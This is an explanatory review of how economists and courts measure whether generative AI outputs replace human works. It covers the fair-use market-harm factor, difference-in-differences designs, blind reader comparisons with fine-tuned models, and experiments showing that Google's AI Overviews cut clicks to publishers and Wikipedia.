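# Measuring whether generative model outputs substitute for the works they were trained on

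## What it means for a model's output to replace a work

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. ChatGPT, for example, writes text, and Midjourney makes pictures. Developers train a model on a very large collection of existing works, adjusting its internal settings step by step until it can produce plausible new material of the same kind. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) cites an estimate that Midjourney's developers used over 100 million images without the owners' consent. Many of the people who made such works sell them for a living, and a model's output often reaches the same customers.

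Economists have begun to measure how far model output replaces human work. In the United States, the answer affects whether developers may copy protected works for training without permission. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is "fair use", and the fourth is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. The Supreme Court has twice called this factor the most important of the four, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

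"Replacement" covers several different events, however, and good evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

### Substitutes and complements

One good is a substitute for another if making it cheaper or more available reduces demand for the other, and a complement if doing so raises that demand. Both definitions depend on what buyers do, so resemblance alone does not show that an output substitutes for a work. A generated picture may look exactly like a photograph without reducing the photographer's income, because the person who uses it would never have paid for a photograph.

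Copying a work does not always produce a substitute for it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, compare two episodes. Around 2000, unpaid music files on Napster were almost perfect substitutes for paid recordings, and music copyright holders' revenue fell steeply. Google Books also copied thousands of whole works but showed searchers only short snippets, and the economists Nagaraj and Reimers found that a book's presence in the database stimulated demand for it. IPWatchdog's *'Artificially Intelligent' Economics of Fair Use* (2025) cites a 2013 study of parody music videos on YouTube, which found no evidence that substitution harmed the copyright holders.

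The same tool can also be a complement for one person and a substitute for another. A chatbot that helps a novelist draft faster complements her labour. If readers then buy her extra books instead of another novelist's, that other novelist faces a substitute.

### Three kinds of replacement

Work-level substitution occurs when a model's output replaces a sale or reading of one identifiable work. Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation of a local hospital. A reader asks a chatbot what the newspaper found, gets a four-sentence summary and never opens the article. The publisher has lost a visit to that specific article.

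Market dilution is a more diffuse harm, in which many new outputs together reduce the sales of human works of the same kind, or the attention they get, without copying any one of them. For example, a blogger who needs a picture of a tennis ball might license a generated one from a stock photo site instead of a photographer's. No photographer can show that the blogger would otherwise have chosen hers. The Copyright Office gives the example of romance novels. If thousands of generated ones go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of those written by people. Generated books may also hurt authors just by making their work harder to find. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's language models, expected dilution to affect some authors more than others. The judge thought generated mysteries would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales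 but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by replacement. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to mean two declines, one in revenue per book and one in the market share of books with no detected AI text. The two do not always occur together, because human authors can lose market share and still earn more if the market grows fast enough.

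In labour substitution, a buyer uses a model instead of hiring a person to make something new. For example, a café owner who would have paid a designer for a logo generates one instead. No existing work loses a sale, because the designer's logo was never made. The designer loses a commission, possibly to a model that wasn't trained on any of her work.

Some cases are borderline. Customers of Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, two large stock image sites, can now prompt a built-in generator instead of licensing a contributor's photograph, as Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. The right test is what the buyer would otherwise have done. This buyer would have licensed an existing picture, so the case belongs with dilution, even though the behaviour resembles the café owner's.

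### Training and retrieval

The hospital summary also raises the question of how the article got into the answer. Training happens before the model goes into service, and it mixes a work's influence with that of everything else in the collection. Retrieval happens when a user asks a question, and the system fetches a particular page because it is relevant and summarises it. A chatbot with web access can therefore summarise an article published this morning even if its model finished training last spring.

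Website owners can set different rules for training and search. OpenAI runs one crawler (a program that collects web pages) called GPTBot for training and another called OAI-SearchBot for search results, and a site can allow either one while blocking the other. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot is asking OpenAI not to train on its pages, but those pages can still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

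The Copyright Office also treats retrieval separately from training. It considers retrieval less likely to count as a new and different use when the result is a summary or abridgement of a news article, and it points out that users who get what they need from the answer will not pay for the original. Measuring a publisher's lost visits may therefore provide considerable evidence about retrieval but almost none about training.

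### Two counterfactuals

Any claim that AI reduced someone's sales compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the cause under study. Studies of generative AI, and especially the arguments based on them, tend to conflate two counterfactuals: a world without generative AI, and a world with the same AI except that it was not trained on the work in question.

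A little notation keeps them apart. Let S₀ be a photographer's sales in a world with no generative AI, S₁ her sales if the model existed but had not trained on her pictures, and S₂ her actual sales. Then

S₀ − S₂ = (S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂)

The left side is the total sales she lost to generative AI. The first bracket is what she would have lost to a model trained only on other people's pictures, and the second is the additional loss from training on hers. For example, if S₀ is 100 and S₂ is 70, she lost 30 sales. If S₁ is 72, training on her work accounts for 2 of them. If S₁ is 98, it accounts for 28. A study's finding that she lost 30 sales is equally consistent with both.

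Almost every market study estimates only the left side, because researchers need an event that changes the market at a known date, such as the launch of a model or a marketplace's decision to admit generated work, and these events introduce a fully trained model. To observe S₁, someone would have to train a second model without the photographer's pictures and offer it to comparable customers in a real market. Developers have little reason to do that for one photographer, let alone for each of the millions of people whose work is in the training data.

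Evidence that generated pictures compete with human ones is easily mistaken for evidence that they replace the works a model was trained on. Goldberg and Lam studied a stock image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would admit generated pictures, and their study shows generated and human pictures competing on the same site. As Waikar reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), Goldberg takes the results to suggest that generated outputs are substitutes for "the human-created inputs". But the study does not establish that the human pictures on the site were used in training, or that leaving them out would have saved any of their sales.

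How big might the second bracket be? Luo and colleagues supply a mechanism, in a theoretical model of a platform with two creators, H (higher quality) and L (lower quality). The quality of the platform's AI is

q_AI = q_base + τ_H·q_H·s_H + τ_L·q_L·s_L

where q_base is its quality before it trains on either creator, q_H and q_L are the quality of each creator's work, and each τ is the fraction of that quality that carries over. Each s equals 1 if the platform trains on that creator and 0 if it does not. Setting s_L to 0 therefore gives the no-training counterfactual for creator L. The AI gets worse, and customers whose tastes lie close to L's style also have to put more effort into their prompts. So in this model, training on a creator makes the AI a stronger rival for precisely that creator's own customers.

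With two creators, each one matters a lot, but real training collections are vastly larger. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) examines what happens as the collection grows. It represents each work as a point in space and, in the simplest case, lets the generator produce any blend of existing points. Removing a work from the crowded middle then changes nothing, because blends of other works can reach the same point, but removing one at the outer edge makes some outputs impossible. The paper proves that if highly unusual works are rare enough, the share of possible outputs that depend on any single work shrinks toward zero as the collection grows. If unusual works are more common, some dependence can persist however large the collection gets. This result concerns what a model can generate, not what sells, but it gives a reason to suspect that the second bracket is small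 for a typical work.

The result also depends on how many works are removed from the training data. Liang and Lu remove one work at a time. The judge in *Kadrey* held that the proper comparison is with language models not trained on any copyrighted books, which means removing all of them at once. The two methods can give opposite answers. Removing any one of a thousand similar romance novels might not affect a model's writing, while removing all thousand might make its romance writing much worse.

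### From falling sales to an estimate

Even the simpler comparison, with a world without generative AI, requires more evidence than a fall in sales. Getty Images' revenue from creative pictures, its core stock licensing business, fell by 4.5% in 2024. *The Silent Collapse*, a report by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, presents this as part of generative AI's erosion of photo licensing, but acknowledges that neither Getty nor Shutterstock explicitly attributes losses to AI. The decline might equally come from tighter advertising budgets or a cheaper competitor, and the figure alone cannot separate these causes. Rising revenue doesn't rule out substitution either. Shutterstock's revenue grew 7% that year, partly because it had bought another company and was licensing content to AI developers.

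Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) says it is almost impossible to isolate the effect of one company's model from the many other influences on a work's sales. That is probably right for a single model and a single book. To measure the effect of generative AI as a whole on a large group of works, researchers have a standard method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in an affected group. The numbers below are invented monthly sales of human-made photographs in two categories of an imaginary marketplace.

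| Invented numbers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category that admits generated images | 1,000 | 820 | −180 |
| Category that bans them | 600 | 550 | −50 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −180 − (−50) = −130. Sales fell by 50 in the category that generated images could not enter, so the method assumes that they would also have fallen by 50 in the other category, to 950, without generated images. They fell to 820 instead. An analyst who looked only at the first row would attribute all 180 lost sales to generated images, while one who looked only at the "after" column might conclude that the images did no harm, since the category that admits them still sells more.

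That assumption, called parallel trends, is that both groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Nobody can observe whether it holds, so researchers usually check that the two groups moved together beforehand. This makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. If photographs in the first category were already going out of fashion, part of the 130 is unrelated to AI.

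*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further assumptions. The first is no spillover, meaning that the event does not affect the comparison group. Photographers who give up on the first category could start uploading to the second, or buyers could move from one to the other, and the second category would then no longer show what an undisturbed market looks like. The second assumption is no anticipation, meaning that people do not react before the event. In the marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied, uploads of human-made images fell during the six months between the announcement of the site's policy and its taking effect, so they estimated that period separately.

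The study's actual comparison group was pictures containing brands, where the site did not allow generated images. The Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives the latest figures, an 82% rise in total image sales and a 28% fall in sales of images made without AI. Total sales can rise while sales of images made without AI fall because cheap production adds variety, which attracts buyers, including some who would have licensed nothing before.

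On those percentages, a market that would have sold 100 images, all human-made, instead sells roughly 182, of which 72 are human-made and 110 generated. If each generated image displaced at most one human-made image, about 28 of the 110 replaced a human-made one and the other 82 were additional sales. Counting every generated sale as a lost human one would therefore overstate the loss about fourfold. Photographers still lose about 28 sales, and they don't benefit from the market's growth unless they start selling generated images too.

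### What researchers can observe

Researchers mostly work with whatever a marketplace or website happens to record, and each measure has its own gaps.

| Outcome | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Sales | The price paid, and why a buyer who left did so |
| Prices | How many orders remain, and jobs that no longer reach the market |
| Job postings | Work arranged privately, and whether anyone was hired or at what rate |
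| Uploads | Whether anybody looked at the work or paid for it |
| Clicks | What a visit was worth, and whether the reader would have paid |
| Earnings | People who have quit, and the hours behind the income |

Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how many times. They argue that this is a close proxy for the number of sales, because buyers value unused images and 73% of the images in their data had never sold. The site charged the same price for every image, so the effect of competition could not appear in prices. Buyers who generate their own images elsewhere are even harder to detect. Goldberg and Lam think this is less likely among the site's customers, who pay largely for reputable sourcing and clear rights.

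When prices can change, sales and income may not move together. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) provides useful evidence because it treats prices, order volume and revenue on a Chinese art commission platform as separate outcomes. If prices drop and orders multiply, artists as a group can earn more even though each picture earns less.

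Uploads come closest to measuring crowd-out, in which human producers produce less or leave because generated works have entered their market. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) tracks uploads and viewer attention on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. Upload counts don't distinguish an illustrator who stopped posting out of discouragement from one who found better-paid work elsewhere.

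Individual people's earnings are hard to get, though they seem like the measure that would settle whether a model's output replaces a work. Chakrabarty and colleagues have daily sales and prices for more than 14,000 self-published novels, but their revenue figures include Amazon's commission. They also count by the name on the cover, so a writer with five pen names appears as five authors, each with a fraction of the income.

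## Blind comparisons of human and machine work

A blind comparison directly tests whether people like generated work as much as human work. Researchers show people both kinds without saying which is which, and ask them to rate the works or choose between them. They hide the source because people tend to give lower ratings to work they believe a machine made. Sales records can show that people are buying less human work, but they seldom show whether buyers liked the generated work as much.

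Buyers will rarely substitute generated work for human work unless they like it about as much or it is cheap enough to make up the difference. A blind comparison tests the first of these conditions. It cannot measure lost sales, because the judges are not spending their own money.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 trained writers with three language models. Nearly all the writers were graduates of or students in leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the voice of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. The instructions contained 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage, from which the writer had to write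 a new version. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 per excerpt.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. First, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the model would be asked to write in the test out of the training set.

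The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The researchers also recruited general readers online, 131 in the first version of the paper and 516 in a later revision. Judges saw a human excerpt next to a machine excerpt and picked the one that was better written. In a separate round, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. After fine-tuning, for example, the experts chose the AI excerpt as the closer imitation 74% of the time. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 74/26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human one were 26/74, or about 0.35, so the odds ratio was roughly 8. The experts picked the AI excerpt nearly three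 times as often as the human one, but the ratio is easy to misread as eight times as often. The paper describes the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, although they picked the human excerpt about two and a half times as often.

The revised results are below. Ratios above 1 favour AI, and the percentages show how often judges chose the AI excerpt.

| Judges and question | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
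|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts clearly rejected the AI writing produced by prompting, while general readers slightly preferred its quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, although the experts did so by a fairly narrow margin on quality. In the first version of the paper, the two groups' preferences for the fine-tuned writing were about the same. With the larger sample, general readers favoured it by a significantly wider margin than experts did.

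Part of the change might come from dropping two of the three models, but GPT-4o's own result rose from 19% to 58% among experts judging quality. Fine-tuning seems to have removed features of the writing that experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more detectable prompted text was, the less experts liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link.

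These figures come from thousands of judgements but only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one per author. On style, the AI's success rate ranged from 18% for Tony Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. Because each author's figure depends on a single machine excerpt, chance differences in draft quality could explain much of that range. GPT-4o also corrected the fine-tuned excerpts' grammar and smoothed awkward or illogical phrasing before anyone judged them.

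Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. A writer would earn $25,000 for that many words at the study's rates, so Chakrabarty and colleagues put the saving at 99.7%. Generating the text accounted for $3 of the AI cost, so a second manuscript in the same voice would cost about $3 more. But they acknowledge that the comparison leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a publishable book, and that work could easily cost more than the AI costs they counted.

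*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026), a follow-up, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of quality comparisons under prompting and AI writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. These figures do not independently confirm the first paper. Both papers have the same 28 writers, 50 authors and ethics approval number, so the follow-up looks like a further analysis of the same experiment. Its percentages are more lopsided than the first paper's because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. If each expert has a 73% chance of choosing the human excerpt, a majority of three will choose it about 82% of the time.

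The follow-up has more useful evidence on why people chose as they did. General readers preferred writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about narrative voice and the handling of detail. They agreed with one another moderately well, scoring between 0.41 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. General readers scored between 0.07 and 0.22. The low agreement among general readers suggests that generated writing could win some customers even where most readers prefer the human version, and that human writing could win some where most prefer the generated version.

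### An earlier test with advertising images

*The power of generative marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2024) had already reported similar comparisons with pictures, using seven image generators released between October 2023 and February 2024. The researchers took 2,400 human-made marketing images, used software to describe each one in words, and fed the descriptions to the generators. Online raters then scored the originals and the 10,320 generated versions from 1 to 7. Four of the seven generators scored higher than the human images on quality, but by small margins, with the best, Adobe's Firefly 2, ahead by 0.16 points. Only one generator scored higher than the human images on realism.

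A second test compared the generators with freelance designers, who charged $100 an image. Both worked from the same four briefs for Red Bull advertisements, and 1,575 people each rated one picture. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 0.65 points above the freelancers on quality and 0.42 on creativity. It led by less than 0.01 on intention to buy the drink, which is not a detectable difference. The freelancers had no chance to revise, and one of them drew a lime-flavoured can when the brief asked for mint, a mistake a real client would probably have asked them to fix.

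In the third test, Hartmann and colleagues ran live banner advertisements for a marketing course on Meta's advertising platform for five days in early 2024. One banner used a $9 stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces, which a marketing professional had chosen, and seven used generated versions of it. The DALL-E 3 banner drew 133 clicks from 16,579 showings (0.80%), while the stock photo drew 98 clicks from 18,531 showings (0.53%). The DALL-E 3 banner's click rate was about 50% higher, and the gap is too large to put down to chance, even allowing for the fact that seven generated banners were tested.

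That was the best of the seven, however. Two others did slightly better than the stock photo and four did worse. Together, the generated banners got 708 clicks from 134,885 showings, or 0.52%. The stock photo they imitated had the same rate across the study's two campaigns. The test used only one photograph and one product, so it shows little about stock photos in general.

An advertiser may choose a generated image even if it only performs as well as a stock photo. A DALL-E 3 image cost 4 cents, so the price of the photo would buy 225 of them, and the advertiser could test several and keep the best. The advertiser buys the picture, and clicks are close to what the advertiser wants. The people clicking don't care who took it. Performance is therefore much stronger evidence of substitution for advertising pictures than for novels, although the experiment did not observe any advertiser giving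 up stock photos.

### From preferring an excerpt to buying a book

A reader can judge voice from a 450-word passage, but not whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their results support no conclusion about long texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend the short format by arguing that it isolates the voice and quality a writer has to sustain in a longer work, and they point out that people can already assemble books from short generated pieces with some steering. Both points are reasonable explanations of why book-length substitution might happen, but neither is a measurement of it. Sales of AI-written novels are better evidence, and a later section covers them.

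The choice of task also matters. Every excerpt retold a passage by a celebrated author, so neither the writers nor the models had to come up with a subject. The writers were also imitating someone else's voice for a flat fee, and one of them said afterwards that it had felt partly like labour done for pay. However, they could choose which authors to imitate and take as long as they liked, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such an accomplished group makes the test a hard one for AI. That seems right for imitation but is less clear for original fiction, where a writer's own ideas count for more.

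The experiment compared machine imitations of celebrated authors such as Han Kang with students' imitations, never with the authors' own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that judges might have recognised the original passages or found them online, which would have spoiled the blinding. The precaution was sensible, but it means the experiment can't show that anyone prefers generated text to the author's own. The comparison most resembles a publisher's choice between hiring a ghostwriter and using a model, so it is fairly direct evidence about labour substitution and much weaker evidence about lost sales of an existing novel.

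Blinding also removes the effect of an author's reputation. Many people buy an Atwood novel because Atwood wrote it. The judge in *Kadrey* expected well-known authors to lose little for this reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that their results suggest otherwise, since readers preferred imitations of the authors whose distinctive voices sell their books. But the judge's point was about names, and the readers in the experiment saw no names. The result shows that a distinctive style gives less protection than one might think. The experiment did not test how much protection a well-known name gives, and an unknown novelist has little protection from either name or style.

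Readers also have to find the generated book. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people are about to buy a human-written novel, and 700 of them would prefer a certain generated one in a blind test. If only 100 of the 1,000 come across the generated book, about 70 of them would prefer it. If half of those 70 won't buy a book by an unfamiliar name, and a third of the rest buy both books, the human author loses about 23 sales. If 500 people came across the generated book, the loss would be five times as large with the same blind preference. Cheap production could increase losses in this way by putting many more generated titles in front of readers.

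People may not be willing to pay for a preference, even one they act on. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate text from four unnamed AI models and bid for access to the models. The bidding method sets the price at random and sells only to those who bid at least that much, so nobody gains by bidding above or below what the access is worth to them. Participants had consistent stylistic preferences, but their bids were not significantly related to how good they thought the writing looked. The sample was small, and every text came from a machine, so the study did not measure the premium for human work.

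### What happens when buyers know

In most labelling experiments, people judge work less favourably when they are told that AI generated it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, 565 people gave identical paintings lower marks for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made. Across 13 others, with more than 3,000 participants in total, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In an older study of news articles, readers favoured text labelled as human-written over identical text labelled as computer-written, even though computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility in a blind test. A preference found in a blind test can therefore shrink or reverse once people know the source.

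These experiments measured opinions, so how much of this carries over to spending is much less certain. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) asked readers what they thought of a fictitious author before and after telling them how much of a text AI had generated or edited. The experiments in *How to Disclose?* (2026) are closer to a market because they ask whether people would back real Kickstarter projects. But every participant reads some disclosure and only its wording changes, so the results can show which wording puts off fewer backers, but not how much support a project loses by disclosing rather than staying silent. In October 2026, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) still listed the effect of reliable labels on willingness to pay as something to test next.

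*Beauty Is Human* also found that people tend to attribute art they like to humans, whatever its real source. If so, the generated works that compete best are the ones buyers are least likely to suspect are generated, and labels might reduce demand for those works the most. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest prominent disclosure as a possible remedy for market harm, assuming informed readers would be less inclined to choose AI, but they did not test this. The assumption seems safer for literary fiction, where readers may value a human mind behind the book, than for a generic banner image.

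Without reliable labels, readers can also suspect books written by people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that readers on Amazon can suspect any title whose origin they cannot verify. One writer whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed had become a more paranoid reader and expected people to find it harder to pick up a book at random, especially one by a new author. A new novelist could therefore lose sales even among readers who never buy a generated book, and a blind comparison would not measure that loss.

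## Search summaries and visits to news and reference sites

Since May 2024, Google has put generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links on many of its results pages in the United States. Unlike judges in a blind comparison, searchers seldom compare human and machine text side by side. When a reader is content with the summary, the publisher loses a visit. Researchers can count visits much more easily than lost book sales.

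### Hiding the summaries at random

Google decides which searches get a summary, so searches with summaries also differ in other ways from those without. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by using a browser extension that removed the summaries for some people and left them for others. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked each person's recent browsing history to exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 entered the study. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), so the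 study is less able to detect small effects than they intended.

The extension randomly assigned people to one of three groups as they enrolled. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted each summary as the page loaded and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It recorded everyone's searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

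The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show a summary, even if it then deleted it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kinds of search in both groups. For each search s by person i, they estimated

Y_is = γ + β·T_i + ε_is

where Y is the number of clicks to outside websites, T is 1 if the extension was hiding summaries from that person and 0 if it wasn't, and ε is everything else that affects clicking. The average number of clicks with summaries is γ, and β is what hiding them adds. Chance decided who was in each group, so the estimate doesn't need the parallel trends assumption.

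Agarwal and Sen released a first draft in April 2026 and a revision in June. These are their results for searches where Google offered a summary.

| Version and outcome | Summary visible | Summary hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| June, clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| April, searches with no click | 72% | 54% | +33% |
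| June, searches with no click | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |

In June, β was 0.62 − 0.37 = 0.25. Hiding the summaries therefore raised clicks by about two-thirds (0.25/0.37) or, equivalently, showing them cut clicks by about 40% (0.25/0.62). "Zero-click" searches, which end without a visit to an outside site through an ordinary link, rose by 19 percentage points, or about a third.

The two versions barely differ on these figures. The June version covers 68,089 searches instead of 70,132, and adds tests by type of search and tests of what people did after clicking. The seminar abstract for the revision, Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, also reports that ad clicks did not change. But people made only about 0.02 ad clicks per affected search in the April data, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

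Two checks support the main estimate. On searches where Google offered no summary, the groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in April), as expected if the extension changed nothing else. After the main two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, hiding summaries from people who had been seeing them and showing them to those who had not. Sen said in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the results were much the same.

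Nearly all of the loss came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search with a summary at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. For summaries lower down, they made 0.68 clicks with the summary showing and 0.69 with it hidden. The first ordinary link lost the most clicks, roughly half. Moving summaries down the page might restore many of the visits, but the experiment did not test that. Google chose the positions, and it may put summaries lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

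### What readers gained

In a survey at the end of the study, both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for the quality of information, and found information equally easy to find. If summaries save people the trouble of opening a page, one would expect the group that saw them to be more satisfied. Agarwal and Sen conclude in an article for ProMarket that summaries can replace visits without measurably improving the user's experience.

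The survey might not have been sensitive enough to detect an improvement. Agarwal told Seufert that people may not remember a small convenience two weeks later. The survey did detect a strong dislike of AI Mode, which scored more than a point lower on overall satisfaction, but a daily annoyance is easier to remember than a few seconds saved. Equal satisfaction is also consistent with substitution, because if people are just as happy with the summary as with the page, the two are close substitutes.

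The experiment also measured whether summaries changed the number of searches, because they could send publishers more readers overall if they made people search more. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw summaries made 98 searches on average, about 5 more than those who didn't. The margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so the finding of "no change" is weak: the data are consistent with summaries reducing searches by a tenth or increasing them by more than a quarter. Total clicks per person are more informative, since they reflect any change in how often people search. On searches where Google offered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 clicks over the two weeks, about a third fewer than the 23 to 24 made by people who didn't.

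People made 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the control group. Many people assigned to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who remained are unlikely to be typical. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### From affected searches to a site's traffic

The 39.8% applies only to searches where Google offers a summary, which were 41% of the total in the revised data. Over all searches in the April draft, people who saw summaries made 0.52 clicks per search and people who didn't made 0.64, a difference of 19%. Part of that difference comes from searches with no summary, where the groups differed slightly, probably by chance. Searches where Google offers a summary account for a loss of about 15%.

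An individual site's loss depends on how many of its visits would have come from affected searches:

loss of search visits = share from affected searches × 39.8%

Suppose a news site would get 1,000 visits a day from Google without summaries, and 150 of them (15%) would come from searches that now trigger one. It loses 39.8% of the 150, or about 60 visits, which is 6% of its Google visits. If Google supplies 40% of all its visits, it loses about 2.4% of its total. A site that explains medical terms might get 700 of its 1,000 Google visits from searches that trigger summaries, and it would lose about 280, or 28%.

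Both calculations assume that the site's loss per affected search equals the average, but it could easily be higher or lower. The experiment pools clicks to every kind of website and gives no separate estimate for news. PPC Land reports a clear effect on searches for information, which were 71% of all searches. The effects on searches for a particular website and on searches to buy something were indistinguishable from zero, but these groups were smaller and the estimates noisier. A reference site therefore probably has more to lose than a newspaper whose readers search for it by name.

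The participants were also paid volunteers using desktop computers, so the results may not hold for phones.

### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied the actual launch of Google's search summaries on a much larger scale. Using the Wikimedia Foundation's monthly counts of visits from search engines to each Wikipedia article, they compared English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where summaries arrived in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google did not show summaries by default until 2025.

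The study uses a difference-in-differences design and compares proportional changes in search visits. The English articles had nearly seven times as many search visits as the German ones, so subtracting one absolute change from the other would make little sense. These are the averages for the 499,927 articles in the German comparison.

| Monthly search visits per article | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | After ÷ before |
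|---|---|---|---|
| English version | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German version | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Visits to the English articles fell by nearly 16%, while visits to the German versions, which were not exposed to the summaries, fell by 11%. English visits therefore fell by roughly 5.5% relative to German (0.843/0.892 ≈ 0.945). The study's regression estimated the fall at 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month.

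This estimate should be far below 39.8% because it averages over all visits from search engines, including those by readers in countries without summaries and those from searches that never triggered one. If American readers accounted for the whole decline, they would have made about 14% fewer visits. The actual figure for them is probably lower, because Google extended summaries to the United Kingdom, India and four other countries in August 2024. The estimate should also be lower because Wikipedia is among the sources that the summaries cite most often, and some readers follow those links.

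The size of the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Earlier results from the same project put the loss at about 15%, a figure that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) repeats. The October 2026 revision uses German and French articles for comparison and finds a loss about a third as large. Another comparison, using Japanese articles from before Google launched summaries in Japan, gives 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan sensibly treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect, since the Japanese edition's readers differ more from the English edition's.

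They also tested how far the parallel-trends assumption could fail before the result disappeared. The loss remains distinguishable from zero if the editions drifted apart after May by up to 40% of the largest monthly divergence before May (35% for French). A divergence as large as that earlier one would therefore leave the result in doubt. The study is decent evidence that summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia, but much weaker evidence on whether the reduction was 5% or 15%.

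### Pew's browsing panel

Before the experiment, the most familiar evidence came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary link on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary itself about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

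The gap between 8% and 15% reflects both the effect of the summary and the kind of search that triggers it. Someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" wants one fact and may be happy to read it on the results page, as people did long before AI Overviews, while someone who types "reddit" wants to go to Reddit. Google is much more likely to show a summary to the first person, who would have been less likely to click even without one.

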